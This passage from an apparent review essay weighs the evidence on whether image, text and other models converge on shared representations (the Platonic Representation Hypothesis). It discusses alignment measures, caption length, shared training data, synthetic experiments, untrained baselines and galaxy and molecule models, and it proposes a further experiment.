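The two accounts are compatible, since removing the wording leaves whatever the captions have in common. But what they share need not be finely detailed. He and colleagues found that averaging also helped when the captions were reduced to their nouns or had their words scrambled.

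The results of He and colleagues therefore don't contradict those of Koepke and colleagues. Averaging discards the differences among the captions, which turns a many-to-many dataset back into a one-to-one dataset. In the CycleReward test, those differences stay in the gallery and fill up the neighbourhoods. He and colleagues also used a fitted map and CKA, and they acknowledge that they didn't test neighbourhoods.

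Their strongest claim is that the match captures fine distinctions similar to human preferences. Besides the result on preferred images described earlier, they found that captions CLIP rates as better descriptions of an image also match it better. This shows that caption quality matters, but not that two models would choose the same neighbour from hundreds of similar images.

### Longer captions help up to a point

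If image and text models differ because captions leave things out, fuller captions should make them more alike. Huh and colleagues tested this with the Densely Captioned Images dataset, which has very long descriptions. They had a language model summarise each description at several lengths and found that alignment was higher for longer summaries.

Koepke and colleagues extended the test to much longer captions. Gemini described each ImageNet image at lengths from one sentence of under 15 words to about 1,000 words. Alignment rose with caption length until somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with little gain after about 250 words.

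The score for two models of the same modality is a realistic ceiling for these comparisons. On ImageNet, pairs of one image model and one text model reached 83 to 92% of that ceiling in CKA but only 51 to 58% in RSA. On the Wikipedia images, two language models given the same Gemini captions had an RSA between 0.92 and 0.99 at every caption length. With the original Wikipedia captions, two language models from different families scored only 0.75. Short captions therefore reduce agreement even between language models, and studies that rely on them, including most of those on calibration, probably understate how much image and text models share.

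The plateau shows that longer captions stop helping under this method, but missing information could still be the main obstacle. A 1,000-word description may mostly restate what a 250-word one says, or add details that no vision model encodes. The method also averages the vectors of all the tokens, so a detail that takes up five words out of 1,000 has little influence on the result. A language model could register a car's pose and still have nearly the same average vector for two cars in different poses.

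### Three dominant directions

Koepke and colleagues investigated why CKA and RSA give such different impressions, using DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA on 5,000 ImageNet images with 500-word captions. They sorted the directions in each model's vectors by how much the vectors vary along them. They kept only the first few directions, recomputed both scores, and then added the other directions back.

RSA was highest, at about 0.75, when only three directions from each model were kept. With all directions included, RSA fell to 0.55, while CKA fell by only 0.01. The three directions contain 27% of the variance in one model and 31% in the other, but they account for 80% of the weight in CKA, so disagreement in the other directions hardly affects it. Across 12 language models, each tested with individual images and with class averages, RSA peaked at three directions in 23 of 24 cases.

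When Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with two vision models or two language models, restoring the other directions lowered RSA by no more than 0.02. Models of the same modality therefore agree on this finer structure much more than models of different modalities do, which suggests that the other directions are not just noise.

Image and text models may still share more than three directions, because adding directions to three that match very well lowers the overall correlation even if the added ones match moderately well. Herbst and colleagues found that mutual kNN collapsed when they kept far fewer than about 100 dimensions, so agreement about close neighbours depends on many of the smaller directions.

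In work by You and colleagues, models agreed more about which items belong together than about how far apart they are. This could happen merely because one model stretches large distances more than the other while keeping them all in the same order. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested this explanation on 136 pairs of models. Replacing the best straight-line fit between the two models' squared distances with the best order-preserving curve explained only about another 0.1% of the discrepancy, so the models do order many distances differently.

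The same paper separated the links in You and colleagues' spanning trees into those between nearest neighbours and those that join larger groups. About 88% of the links that two models shared were between nearest neighbours. Links between groups still matched more often than chance in at least 93% of model pairs, but showed no clear trend with model size. Image and text models therefore share some large-scale structure, but this measure is weak evidence that they are converging on it.

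### Separate worlds or a capped Platonic representation

Koepke and colleagues interpret their results using an idea from the biologist von Uexküll, who argued that every organism lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick perceives largely gradients of warmth, and a bat perceives largely echoes. On this view, a model's modality and training data determine how it organises its representation, and the representations of models of different modalities overlap only partly. In the earlier version of the paper, they say that future evidence will probably favour von Uexküll over Plato.

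Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, make a similar argument about neural networks and brains. They attribute alignment to overlap in the conditions under which systems develop, not to convergence on a single best representation. They point out that the differences between species, individuals and networks are systematic and adaptive. Most of this evidence concerns living things, so it supports the Umwelt view of image and text models mainly by analogy.

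Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can reasonably reply that the cap on agreement conjectured by Huh and colleagues already allows for information that only one of the models receives. Images and captions share broad content but differ in detail, so one would expect roughly this pattern of strong coarse agreement and weak fine agreement.

Without a way to calculate the cap, though, the capped hypothesis is compatible with almost any plateau. A score that stops at 51% of the ceiling fits, but so would one that stops at 30% or 90%. These results are therefore consistent with the hypothesis but provide little evidence for it.

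The two views disagree about information that images and captions both contain. The capped hypothesis implies that good enough models will treat this information alike and differ only on the rest, while the Umwelt view allows them to organise even shared information differently. The gallery results don't show which view is right, because models that treat shared information alike can still have different nearest neighbours. For example, a vision model and a language model could give the same importance to a car's make, but the car's pose would still determine which of many cars of that make is nearest in the vision model. If the captions don't mention pose, the language model's nearest neighbour will usually be a different car.

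The tests with long captions come closer to settling the question, because a description of almost 1,000 words will often mention the pose. Image and text models still seldom give an item the same nearest neighbour in these tests, which is some evidence for the Umwelt view. The evidence would be stronger if the language model's vectors didn't average over so many words. Ruthardt and colleagues' fitted maps suggest that these vectors contain visual information that ordinary comparisons miss, so the models may differ mainly in how much weight they give to each kind of information. That is still a real difference, because Huh and colleagues define a representation by the similarities it produces, which depend on the weights, but it is much smaller than being unable to represent the same facts.

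Koepke and colleagues propose measuring how much information images and text share by describing an image in words, reconstructing the image from the description alone, and comparing the result with the original. Any information that survives must have been in the text. They doubt that a description of under 1,000 words could preserve a realistic image completely, and they suggest identifying the part that does correspond one-to-one and modelling it separately from the rest. If image and text models still represented that part differently, missing information could not explain the difference.

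## Experiments that vary how much training data and information is shared

Image and text models might agree because they reflect the same world or because they learned from the same web data. Comparing existing models can't separate these explanations. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), who compared 44 vision and language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, write that at this scale "complete independence of training data is unattainable". Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all learned from overlapping collections that include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub, books and Wikipedia. The training sets of CLIP, SigLIP and similar vision models also overlap. Huh and colleagues took their test pairs from Wikipedia, so the language models they tested were probably trained on many of the test captions.

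Shang and colleagues test whether the direction from one item to another is the same in two models. They rotate one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible on one set of image-caption pairs, then compare directions on other pairs. The average cosine between the two models' directions is 0.31 for a vision model and a language model, and almost zero for untrained networks.

They give several reasons to doubt that shared data is the whole explanation, but none of them rules that explanation out. The score for untrained networks shows that architecture alone doesn't produce the agreement, which leaves data as a possible cause. They also point to pairs with very different training sets, such as CLIP and MAE, which learned from ImageNet by filling in hidden parts of pictures. That pair scores 0.38, but both are vision models. Finally, they argue that image data and text data have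 minimal direct overlap, but a photograph and its caption from the same web page still count as a shared item.

Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) provides a more informative comparison. It scores 0.311 with CLIP, which learned from captions, and 0.306 with DINO, which learned from images alone. Training on matched captions therefore doesn't seem necessary for this kind of agreement. On mutual kNN, however, CLIP scores clearly higher than DINOv2, so whether captions matter depends on the measure.

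To find out what causes the agreement, researchers have to train models themselves and decide what the models share.

### Choosing how many training items two models share

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of models and varied the overlap fraction α, the share of training data that the two models have in common. For example, if each model trains on 10,000 images and α is 0.3, then 3,000 images are in both training sets.

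The researchers sometimes split the data by item, so both models still learned about the same kinds of things. Other times they split it by image class or by whole text collection, so one model might learn about ships and trucks while the other learned about cats and frogs. Splitting by class also changes the task, because the two classifiers learn to recognize different classes.

The experiments used an image classifier (ResNet-18), a small language model (nanoGPT) and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress its inputs and rebuild them. CKA between the paired models generally rose with α, with exceptions on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs. A revised version from 2026, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, extends the experiments to large language models and reports the association "across many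 of our settings", but not all.

Li and colleagues did not correct CKA for chance, which makes the absolute level of similarity hard to interpret. The missing correction probably didn't cause the rise, since two networks of fixed width have about the same chance score at every α.

The rise is compatible with the PMI account. That account predicts equal agreement with or without shared items if the same things occur together equally often, but it assumes perfect statistics, and small samples differ by chance. If one half of a small dataset happens to contain more dogs on sofas than the other, models trained on the two halves will learn slightly different associations. Sharing items removes some of these differences, and so does collecting more data. The effect of shared items should therefore be largest in small datasets, and may be much weaker for models trained on billions of images.

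Two models with α = 0 can still have a lot in common. When the data are split by items, both models' training data come from the same source and cover the same subjects. Models trained on data from different sources may still share something. *Lost but not erased* (2026) compared speech models trained on separate languages, with no overlap in the data, to find the lowest similarity to expect. It noted that even these models could be somewhat alike, because they had the same task and some speech sounds are very similar across languages.

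### Giving the same images different labels

Li and colleagues also built a dataset, ColorShapeDigit800K, to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the data. Its images can be labelled by colour, shape or digit, so two models can train on identical images to predict different things. A network trained only to predict the colour can discard information about the digit, and vice versa.

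Models whose tasks overlapped more were generally more similar. To compare task overlap with data overlap, the researchers estimated how much information each gives about the similarity score. The mutual information was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 for both together.

These figures suggest that the task matters more than the data, but the evidence is weak. Mutual information measures how well overlap predicts similarity, not how much similarity changes. If more task overlap reliably raised CKA from 0.80 to 0.82, the mutual information could be high despite the tiny effect. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If the two kinds of overlap varied independently, exact estimates in the same units would give a joint value of at least 0.360 + 0.566 = 0.926. Either the two varied together to some extent, or the estimates are rough.

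The result partly supports Huh and colleagues' argument that many tasks push models towards the same representation, because models with the same task do become more alike. But Huh and colleagues also claim that models with different tasks will converge once each has enough of them. To test this stronger claim, researchers would have to increase the number of tasks per model while keeping the overlap between models fixed.

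Models trained on the same data for the same task can still form different representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), researchers trained a classifier repeatedly on CIFAR-10 and found versions that performed about equally well but arranged the classes differently. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one version, and between automobiles and horses in another. The final representation had only two dimensions, which probably exaggerates the differences, because ten classes cannot all be next to each other on a plane. With hundreds of dimensions, a network has more freedom to place trucks near everything they resemble.

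### Information that only one modality contains

An image model and a text model can only agree about information that reaches both, whatever their training sets. In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) directly controlled how much information the modalities shared. They distinguished *redundancy*, the task-relevant information that both modalities contain, from *uniqueness*, the task-relevant information that only one contains. They also varied *heterogeneity*, how differently the modalities express their content. A sentence and its translation are less heterogeneous than a sentence and a video of the same event.

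In their synthetic data, each item consists of random bits. The bits x_r go to both modalities, the bits x_u1 only to the first and the bits x_u2 only to the second:

X₁ = [x_r, x_u1]  and  X₂ = φ([x_r, x_u2])

The function φ is a neural network that scrambles the second modality without losing information, and its number of layers measures heterogeneity. Each item also has a label that depends on eight bits, and the uniqueness U is the number of these bits that the two modalities do not share. With U = 4, for example, the label depends on four shared bits, two bits found only in the first modality and two found only in the second.

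When U = 0, this is the one-to-one world of Huh and colleagues' derivation. Raising U breaks that assumption by a known amount.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained a separate network on each modality to predict the label, then measured alignment as the highest CKA between any two of the networks' layers. Alignment fell as uniqueness rose, at every level of scrambling, and also fell as heterogeneity rose.

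An idealised calculation shows why uniqueness should have this effect. Suppose each network represents every label-relevant bit it receives as a separate feature, all with equal variance. With r shared bits, u₁ bits unique to the first modality and u₂ unique to the second,

CKA = r / √((r + u₁)(r + u₂))

The table gives the values this formula predicts, which are not measurements.

| Uniqueness U | Shared bits | Unique bits in each modality | Idealised CKA |
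|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.00 |

For this toy world, one can calculate the kind of cap on alignment that Huh and colleagues conjectured but did not quantify. The cap depends on which information the networks keep. If both networks with U = 4 discarded their unique bits, their CKA could be 1, but they would predict the label less well. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues conclude that when the modalities contain different information, networks cannot be perfectly aligned and also perform at their best.

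When U = 8, the two networks learn from the two sides of the same items and have the same labels. But the two sides are statistically independent, so they have no information in common, and nothing the networks learn from them can genuinely agree.

### What a deeper network can and cannot fix

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues gave the network for the scrambled modality between one and ten layers. At low uniqueness, alignment rose with the number of layers the network had beyond those in φ, but this relationship was much weaker at high uniqueness.

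The difference makes sense because a deeper network can learn to undo more complicated scrambling, but no network can recover a bit that its input doesn't contain. Similarly, someone who learns French can understand a French description of a car, but still can't tell the car's colour if the description doesn't mention it.

Deeper networks have more layers to search for the highest CKA, which could by itself raise their scores. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the search covered just as many layers at high uniqueness, where depth helped much less. The networks also had only 12 units per layer, so the chance level of CKA should be low for any reasonably large test set.

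If photographs and captions behave like these bits, alignment should rise with model size as models get better at handling the difference in format between pixels and words, then level off once most of the remaining disagreement comes from what captions leave out. Koepke and colleagues report a similar plateau for recent language models, but this doesn't prove the explanation, because real models differ in their objectives as well as their inputs. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained both networks in each pair on the same labels, whereas DINOv2 and LLaMA have no labels in common.

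### Damaging real images and captions

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues then used the models and Wikipedia image-caption pairs from Huh and colleagues' study. They deleted a percentage of the characters in each caption and replaced a percentage of the pixels in each image with random values, treating the percentage as the level of uniqueness. The highest mutual kNN fell as they altered more of the data.

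This is a much less convincing test than the synthetic one. Deleting letters removes information that the caption shared with the image, but it doesn't add useful information that the image lacks. It also produces text unlike most of a language model's training data. A person can still read "twn hll" as "town hall", but a language model will split it into unfamiliar tokens and may represent it badly. Alignment would then fall even though most of the meaning remained.

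The effect on the language models' performance supports the same conclusion. With 5% of the data altered, models that predicted text better also aligned better with DINOv2. At 25% and 45%, this correlation disappeared, and small BLOOM models outperformed all the others. This is probably because some models cope better with misspelt text, which has little to do with how much information text and images share. Removing whole facts from the captions, such as every mention of colour, would be closer to the synthetic experiment.

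### When better models are not more alike

Experiments on the synthetic data also directly tested whether capable models have to be similar. When the data contained no unique information, networks that predicted the label better were also more aligned. As uniqueness rose, the median correlation between performance and alignment fell towards zero, and the correlation was sometimes negative for U above 3. Deeper networks still performed better at every level of uniqueness. Models can therefore improve without becoming more alike, because some of the improvement comes from information that the other modality lacks.

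To test whether this happens with real data, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained 30 networks per modality on each of several video datasets. The table shows how well alignment between vision and text predicted performance in each modality.

| Dataset | What the networks predict | Correlation for vision | Correlation for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEI | Emotion and sentiment | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| MOSI | Sentiment | 0.09 | −0.34 |
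| UR-FUNNY | Humour | −0.33 | 0.35 |
| MUStARD | Sarcasm | 0.53 | 0.01 |

With 30 networks, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.36 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and only one of the eight correlations is. The results therefore don't show a reliable link between alignment and performance on these tasks, but they are also too imprecise to show that alignment does harm.

A dataset of handwritten and spoken digits gave very different results, with correlations of 0.94 for vision and 0.97 for audio. The researchers paired each image with a recording of the same digit, so the two share only the digit, which is also the label. Any network that classifies digits well will sort its inputs into ten groups, and the groups in one modality correspond to those in the other, so strong convergence is almost inevitable. The convergence is also coarse, because a "7" in a particular handwriting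 has no special connection to a "7" in a particular voice.

### Training objectives and test images

A model's training objective can matter as much as its training data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) used CKA to compare 64 existing vision models on 23 image datasets. Thirty had learned to predict labels, 20 had learned from images without labels, and 14 had learned to match images with text. The image-text models were the most similar to one another. Models clustered by training objective, but not clearly by architecture or size.

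Because Ciernik and colleagues did not train these models, they could not fully separate the effects of the training objective from those of the training data. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, and none of them had trained on ImageNet. Some of the similarity among these models could come from their web data.

The paper's title refers to a different result, about whether the relationships between models stay the same when the test images change. Suppose three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 on flowers, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 on satellite images. Every pair scores 0.2 lower on the satellite images, so the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 and the relationships are perfectly consistent. Ciernik and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.756 across all pairs of test datasets. The correlation was highest among models trained on images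 alone, and lowest between label-trained and image-text models. They suggest that labels and captions tie a model to particular categories, which may be of little use on other kinds of images.

Ciernik and colleagues found that training data had little effect on this consistency, but only among models with large and varied training sets. They also compared four architectures, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places365, a collection of scene images. The relationships among the Places365 models were more consistent, perhaps because a narrower subject allows fewer good solutions. However, four models make only six pairs, so each of these correlations is based on six points. They also cite Conwell and colleagues (2024), who found that training data may affect similarity more than architecture or objective does.

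The choice of test images also affects whether accurate models have similar representations. On ImageNet, Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of models that classified the images well despite having low CKA. They found no such pairs on collections with a single subject, such as flowers or pets. Models can classify varied photographs using different cues. One model could recognise a ship mainly by its hull and another by the water around it, but two models that distinguish similar flowers may have to rely on the same details. The researchers conclude that the Platonic hypothesis holds for some sets of images but not others. Their evidence comes only from vision models.

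Balestriero and LeCun's comparison is still the best evidence on how training objectives affect alignment between image and text models. A text network aligned better with the image model DINOv2 after learning to match descriptions of the same image than after learning to predict the next word in the same texts.

### Which kind of overlap causes agreement

These experiments provide evidence for several causes, which are easy to confuse under the heading of "shared data".

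| What researchers varied | What stayed the same | Cause the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Individual training items (Li and colleagues) | Source, subject matter and modality | Shared items, at least in small datasets |
| Classes or text collections (Li and colleagues) | Modality | Shared subject matter and shared task, mixed together |
| Labels on identical images (Li and colleagues) | Images | Shared task |
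| Bits available to both networks (Tjandrasuwita and colleagues) | Items and labels | Shared information |
| Training objective (Balestriero and LeCun) | Texts | Similar training methods |

The evidence for the effect of shared information is the strongest, because Tjandrasuwita and colleagues controlled what each network received and the result follows from a simple argument. This effect also fits the Platonic hypothesis, which requires both modalities to carry information about the same world. Shared training items are a greater challenge to the hypothesis, but Li and colleagues tested their effect only between models of the same modality.

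None of these experiments varies the source of the training data while holding its subject matter fixed. The closest evidence is Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that the later layers of image classifiers fit together less well when one network was trained on ImageNet and the other on Places, but those collections differ in subject matter as well as source.

A direct test would apply Li and colleagues' design across modalities. Researchers would train an image model on a set of photographs and a text model on a set of captions, varying how many of the captions describe those same photographs, then repeat this with captions from a different source. However, small models trained from scratch agree little to begin with. In Balestriero and LeCun's small caption experiment, the best mutual kNN was only about 0.05 above chance, so removing the shared items could lower it by at most that much. Researchers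 would probably need much larger training sets to measure the effect reliably.

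## What happens when the data are unrelated

Models trained on data with no subject matter in common should show no alignment. This sounds obvious, and a sceptic could use it to argue that alignment comes from shared data and not from a shared world.

People use "unrelated" loosely. Envisioning's *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, an online glossary entry, describes measurable alignment between vision and language models trained on "unrelated data", but the images and text those models learned from share a great deal of subject matter. Other experiments with unrelated data change something other than the training data.

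| Control | What researchers change | What a score of zero would show |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Which caption goes with which image | The original score depended on correct pairing |
| Meaningless test inputs | The test images, for example to random pixels | Trained models don't agree about everything |
| Untrained networks | The networks' weights | The agreement comes from training |
| Different subject matter | The training data | Models need common subject matter to agree |

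Only the comparison in the last row tests the claim directly. Shuffling the items reveals nothing about the effect of training data, because even two copies of the same model score about zero when the items no longer match.

### Unfamiliar images and molecules

An informal experiment from 2024 compared image classifiers on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet. The classifiers still agreed with one another on these pictures, but not on randomly generated images. They had learned from ImageNet, so their training data still overlapped and only the test images had changed. The agreement on ImageNet-O therefore doesn't show that models can converge without a shared data distribution, although the experimenter took it as a sign that they can.

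The random images are no better as a test of the claim. Any two pictures of random pixels differ by about the same amount, so small quirks of each network determine which ones are nearest. Two models that represent dogs identically could therefore easily differ in which random images are nearest to each other.

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, studied unfamiliar inputs on a much larger scale, with 59 models. Most of these models process molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, and others take the positions of its atoms. Most of the atom-position models were trained on OMat24, a dataset of inorganic materials, so the researchers treated structures from OMat24 as familiar and molecules from another dataset, OMol25, as unfamiliar.

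On familiar structures, the better a model predicted energies, the more its representation resembled that of the best model. Weak models' representations had little in common, even with one another. Training data also affected similarity more than model design did. An eSEN model and an EqV2 model, both trained on OMat24, were more alike than two eSEN models trained on different data.

Nearly all the models performed badly on the unfamiliar molecules, but their representations were still related. The representations became less similar in which molecules were close neighbours and more similar in their overall arrangement, and they now clustered by model design instead of training data.

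One of the measures behind this result is *information imbalance*. For each item, take its nearest neighbour in model A and find how highly that neighbour ranks in model B. With N items,

Δ(A → B) = 2 × (average rank in B) / N

A Δ value near 0 means that A's nearest neighbours are also close in B, and a value near 1 means that they are no closer than random items. If there are 50,000 items and A's nearest neighbour has an average rank of 500 in B, Δ is only 0.02, which indicates strong agreement. But a measure limited to the 25 nearest neighbours, like the researchers' local measure, would usually find no match, so coarse agreement can rise while local agreement falls.

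The models still agreed on molecules far from their training data, but more coarsely. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a representation with little information. The models' poor energy predictions support that interpretation, although similarity scores alone don't show whether a shared representation is rich or poor. The models might, for example, all be sorting the unfamiliar molecules mainly by size or by the elements they contain.

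Another comparison in the study comes closer to using training data on different subjects. The Orb models were trained on the atom positions of inorganic materials, and MoLFormer on strings describing molecules. On small molecules, Orb and string-based models were more alike than any image-text pair Huh and colleagues measured. An earlier abstract with the same title, covering 49 models, called the agreement between modalities "modest" for molecules and materials.

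These training sets are more related than they look, because the same elements appear in both and many of the same bonding rules apply. For the small molecules in the test, a string also contains most of the relevant information in the atom positions, whereas a caption leaves out much of a photograph. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a similar case, in which seven models of the forces between atoms organised the elements in the same periodic pattern despite different training data, all of which concerned atoms.

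### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has the same design as a trained one but random weights. If untrained networks agree as much as trained ones do, learning is not needed to explain the agreement. Two studies that tested untrained networks appear to contradict each other. Shang and colleagues found almost no agreement between untrained networks about the direction from one item to another. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that untrained models agreed more than trained ones.

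| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Overlap of five nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The CKA scores alone would prove little, because Usama and Chang used the ordinary version, which rises with the number of features in each vector. With 800 items, two unrelated Gaussian representations with 4,096 features each would score about 0.84. The neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, and chance would give less than 0.01, so the untrained models really did agree.

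Untrained language models probably resemble one another because they all processed the same text. An untrained model gives each token a random vector, and its attention mechanism, which mixes information between tokens, spreads almost evenly over the text. The output is therefore close to an average of random vectors. Because these vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, the dot product of two such averages depends mainly on how many tokens the two texts have in common. Texts that use the same words would then have similar representations in every untrained model.

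Shang and colleagues' method would hide much of this agreement. They kept 500 directions from each model and *whitened* the vectors, rescaling them so that every direction had the same variance. Suppose two models agree perfectly on five strong directions that contain 90% of the variance, and not at all on the other 495. If the variance is spread evenly within each group, their CKA is above 0.99. After whitening, the five directions count no more than any others, and the average cosine is about 5/500, or 0.01.

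Both results can therefore be right. The studies also used different texts and extracted the vectors differently, so running both measures on the same untrained models would be a useful check. Shang and colleagues' results show how much the score depends on the measure. In another test, Shang and colleagues took the difference between two models' vectors for the same item and compared the direction of this difference between items. This score was high, between 0.87 and 0.96, for both trained and untrained networks, because it mostly reflects the difference between the two models' average vectors.

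Usama and Chang conclude that training makes language models' representations less alike, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies. Their evidence is mixed, because they also report a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers of trained models, which is higher than the untrained score. Whether trained or untrained models score higher may therefore depend on which layers are compared. Still, the neighbour scores show that untrained language models can represent the same text in substantially similar ways.

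In an untrained image network, the similarities between inputs come from pixels, and in an untrained language model they come from words, so there is no obvious reason for the two sets of similarities to match closely. They could still match a little, since beach photographs are often blue and their captions often contain the word "beach". Image-text studies therefore need an untrained baseline.

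Usama and Chang's trained models also had a higher CKA on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. Models can therefore be more alike on tasks where they perform worse, as they were with the unfamiliar molecules.

### Models of photographs and models of starlight

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from astronomy. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared image models with Specformer, a model trained only on galaxy spectra, which record how much light arrives at each wavelength. Several of the image models were trained only on ImageNet, which has no galaxy category.

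The researchers gave the image models telescope pictures of about 18,600 galaxies and gave Specformer the spectra of the same galaxies. The training sets of Specformer and the ImageNet models differ in items, source and subject matter, so the test pairs are the only link between them. The scores below are calibrated so that zero means chance.

| What the image model learned from | Mutual kNN with Specformer (k = 10) | CKA with Specformer |
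|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (12 models) | 0.006 to 0.011 | 0.16 to 0.37 |
| Web images with text (2 CLIP models) | 0.012 to 0.013 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
| Galaxy pictures (3 AstroPTv2 models) | 0.013 to 0.014 | 0.44 to 0.46 |

A mutual kNN of 0.01 means one shared neighbour for every ten galaxies. That is very low, but the gallery is large, and the score is nearly 20 times the chance rate. *From Plato to Aristotle* reported a median of 0.0085 between image models and language models in a gallery of 16,384 COCO photographs. The ImageNet models and Specformer are thus about as aligned on galaxies as image and language models are on everyday photographs. The comparison is loose, because galaxies vary in fewer ways than photographs do, but it still counts against the claim that models trained on unrelated data show no alignment.

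Borrell and colleagues argue that the agreement must come from shared physical content, since a picture and a spectrum have almost no low-level statistics in common. That is a fair description of the test data, but it doesn't mean the image models learned anything about galaxies, since general visual features may be enough. Galaxies with older stars tend to look redder, and the stars' age also affects the spectrum. A model that learned to represent colour from photographs of fruit could therefore group some galaxies as Specformer does.

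Training does seem to matter somewhat. The AstroPTv2 models, which were trained on galaxy images, scored about 40% higher on mutual kNN than the average ImageNet model. Image models whose vectors better predicted a galaxy's mass, distance and star formation rate also agreed more with Specformer. This held after the researchers accounted for model size and family, although they had excluded the DINOv3 models because these followed a different trend.

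Evidence that the agreement grows with model size is weaker. Duraphe, Smith and colleagues reported in the first version of *The Platonic Universe* that alignment generally rises with model capacity. In the current version, alignment, measured by mutual kNN, rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons. A follow-up with 36 models found no such rise after accounting for model family and the length of the vectors.

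That follow-up, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), found agreement above the shuffled level in all 139 of its comparisons. But in 103 of them, the same network processed pictures of the same galaxies from two telescopes, which tests whether a network's representation stays similar when the telescope changes. Only the 36 comparisons with spectra involve separately trained models.

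The researchers also replaced the vectors from one set of paired telescope images with random numbers, which reduced mutual kNN to 0.02% of its original value. This rules out the size of the vectors as an explanation, but it does not replace a test with an untrained image network, whose vectors, unlike random numbers, still carry some information about a galaxy's brightness, colour and size. Running such a network on the same images would show how much of the agreement with Specformer depends on training.

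Agreement about neighbours also had limited practical value. Duraphe and colleagues fitted a linear formula to a network's vectors for one telescope's pictures to predict redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance. The average R² was 0.50 on other galaxies seen by the same telescope. When the formula was applied to the same network's vectors for the other telescope's pictures, R² was negative for all 31 networks, with a median of −1.43. However, if changing telescopes shifted all the vectors by the same amount, the formula could fail just as badly without the network losing any information about redshift.

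None of these comparisons involves an ordinary language model and photographs, so the evidence about image and text models with unrelated training data is indirect.

### What a null result could prove

The Platonic hypothesis and the sceptical view that alignment depends on shared data both predict no alignment between an image model trained only on galaxies and a language model trained only on legal contracts. Finding none would therefore not favour either view. The hypothesis predicts this result because Huh and colleagues' derivation requires the same events to lie behind both datasets, and no event produces both a galaxy picture and a contract.

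Bayes' rule makes the problem explicit:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | Platonic) / P(result | data overlap)

If the probability of finding no alignment is 0.95 under both accounts, the likelihood ratio is 1, so finding none would not favor either account. Finding alignment would surprise supporters of both accounts and suggest another cause, such as the networks' design or very general features like those that photographs may share with galaxies.

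Choosing the test data is also difficult. Measuring alignment requires pairs of images and texts, and there is no natural way to pair galaxies with contracts. If the researchers used captioned photographs of dogs instead, the inputs would be far from both models' training data, and the score would depend heavily on how each network handles unfamiliar inputs, as it did for the molecules.

Training data from separate sources about the same world would be more informative, because the two accounts then predict different results, provided that "data overlap" means shared items or a shared source, not just shared subject matter. Suppose a null result has a probability of 0.2 under the Platonic account and 0.8 under the overlap account. A null result would then multiply the odds in favour of the overlap account by four, and clear alignment would do the same for the Platonic account.

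The figure of 0.2 is informative only if the models are capable enough. Huh and colleagues expect capable models to converge, so two weak models would probably give a null result whether or not this hypothesis is correct. To rule out weak models as the explanation, researchers would have to show that the same networks align when their training data overlap.

### An experiment with separate sources

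Researchers could distinguish between the accounts by keeping one image model fixed and training the same text network from scratch several times, each time on a different text dataset of the same size. The predictions below are inferences from each account.

| Training text | If shared items cause agreement | If a shared source does | If a shared world does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of the image model's own training photographs | Agreement | Agreement | Agreement |
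| Captions of other photographs from the same websites | Little | Agreement | Agreement |
| Descriptions of the same kinds of things from a separate source | Little | Little | Agreement |
| Text from the same websites with nothing about visible things | Little | Little | Little |

The second row isolates the effect of shared items. The third row is the most important, and its text should come from a source that doesn't share the habits of web photography, such as descriptions people write of their own surroundings from memory. The fourth row is the "unrelated" case, where all three accounts predict the same result.

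The fourth kind of text would also be hard to produce. An article about leash laws mentions dogs and leashes together even if it never describes how they look. Some agreement could therefore remain after researchers tried to remove everything visual, and they would need to check which associations were left.

Researchers should test all the text networks on the same pairs, taken from a source that none of the training sets used. Including an untrained text network would show how much agreement occurs without learning. If some networks modelled ordinary language much better than others, the researchers would also have to separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the training source.

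The experiment might not require a huge model. After learning to predict the next word, Balestriero and LeCun's small text network scored 0.111 with DINOv2, far enough above chance for a drop to be detectable. But it learned from descriptions of web images, so a network trained on text written from memory might score lower even if the source made no difference.

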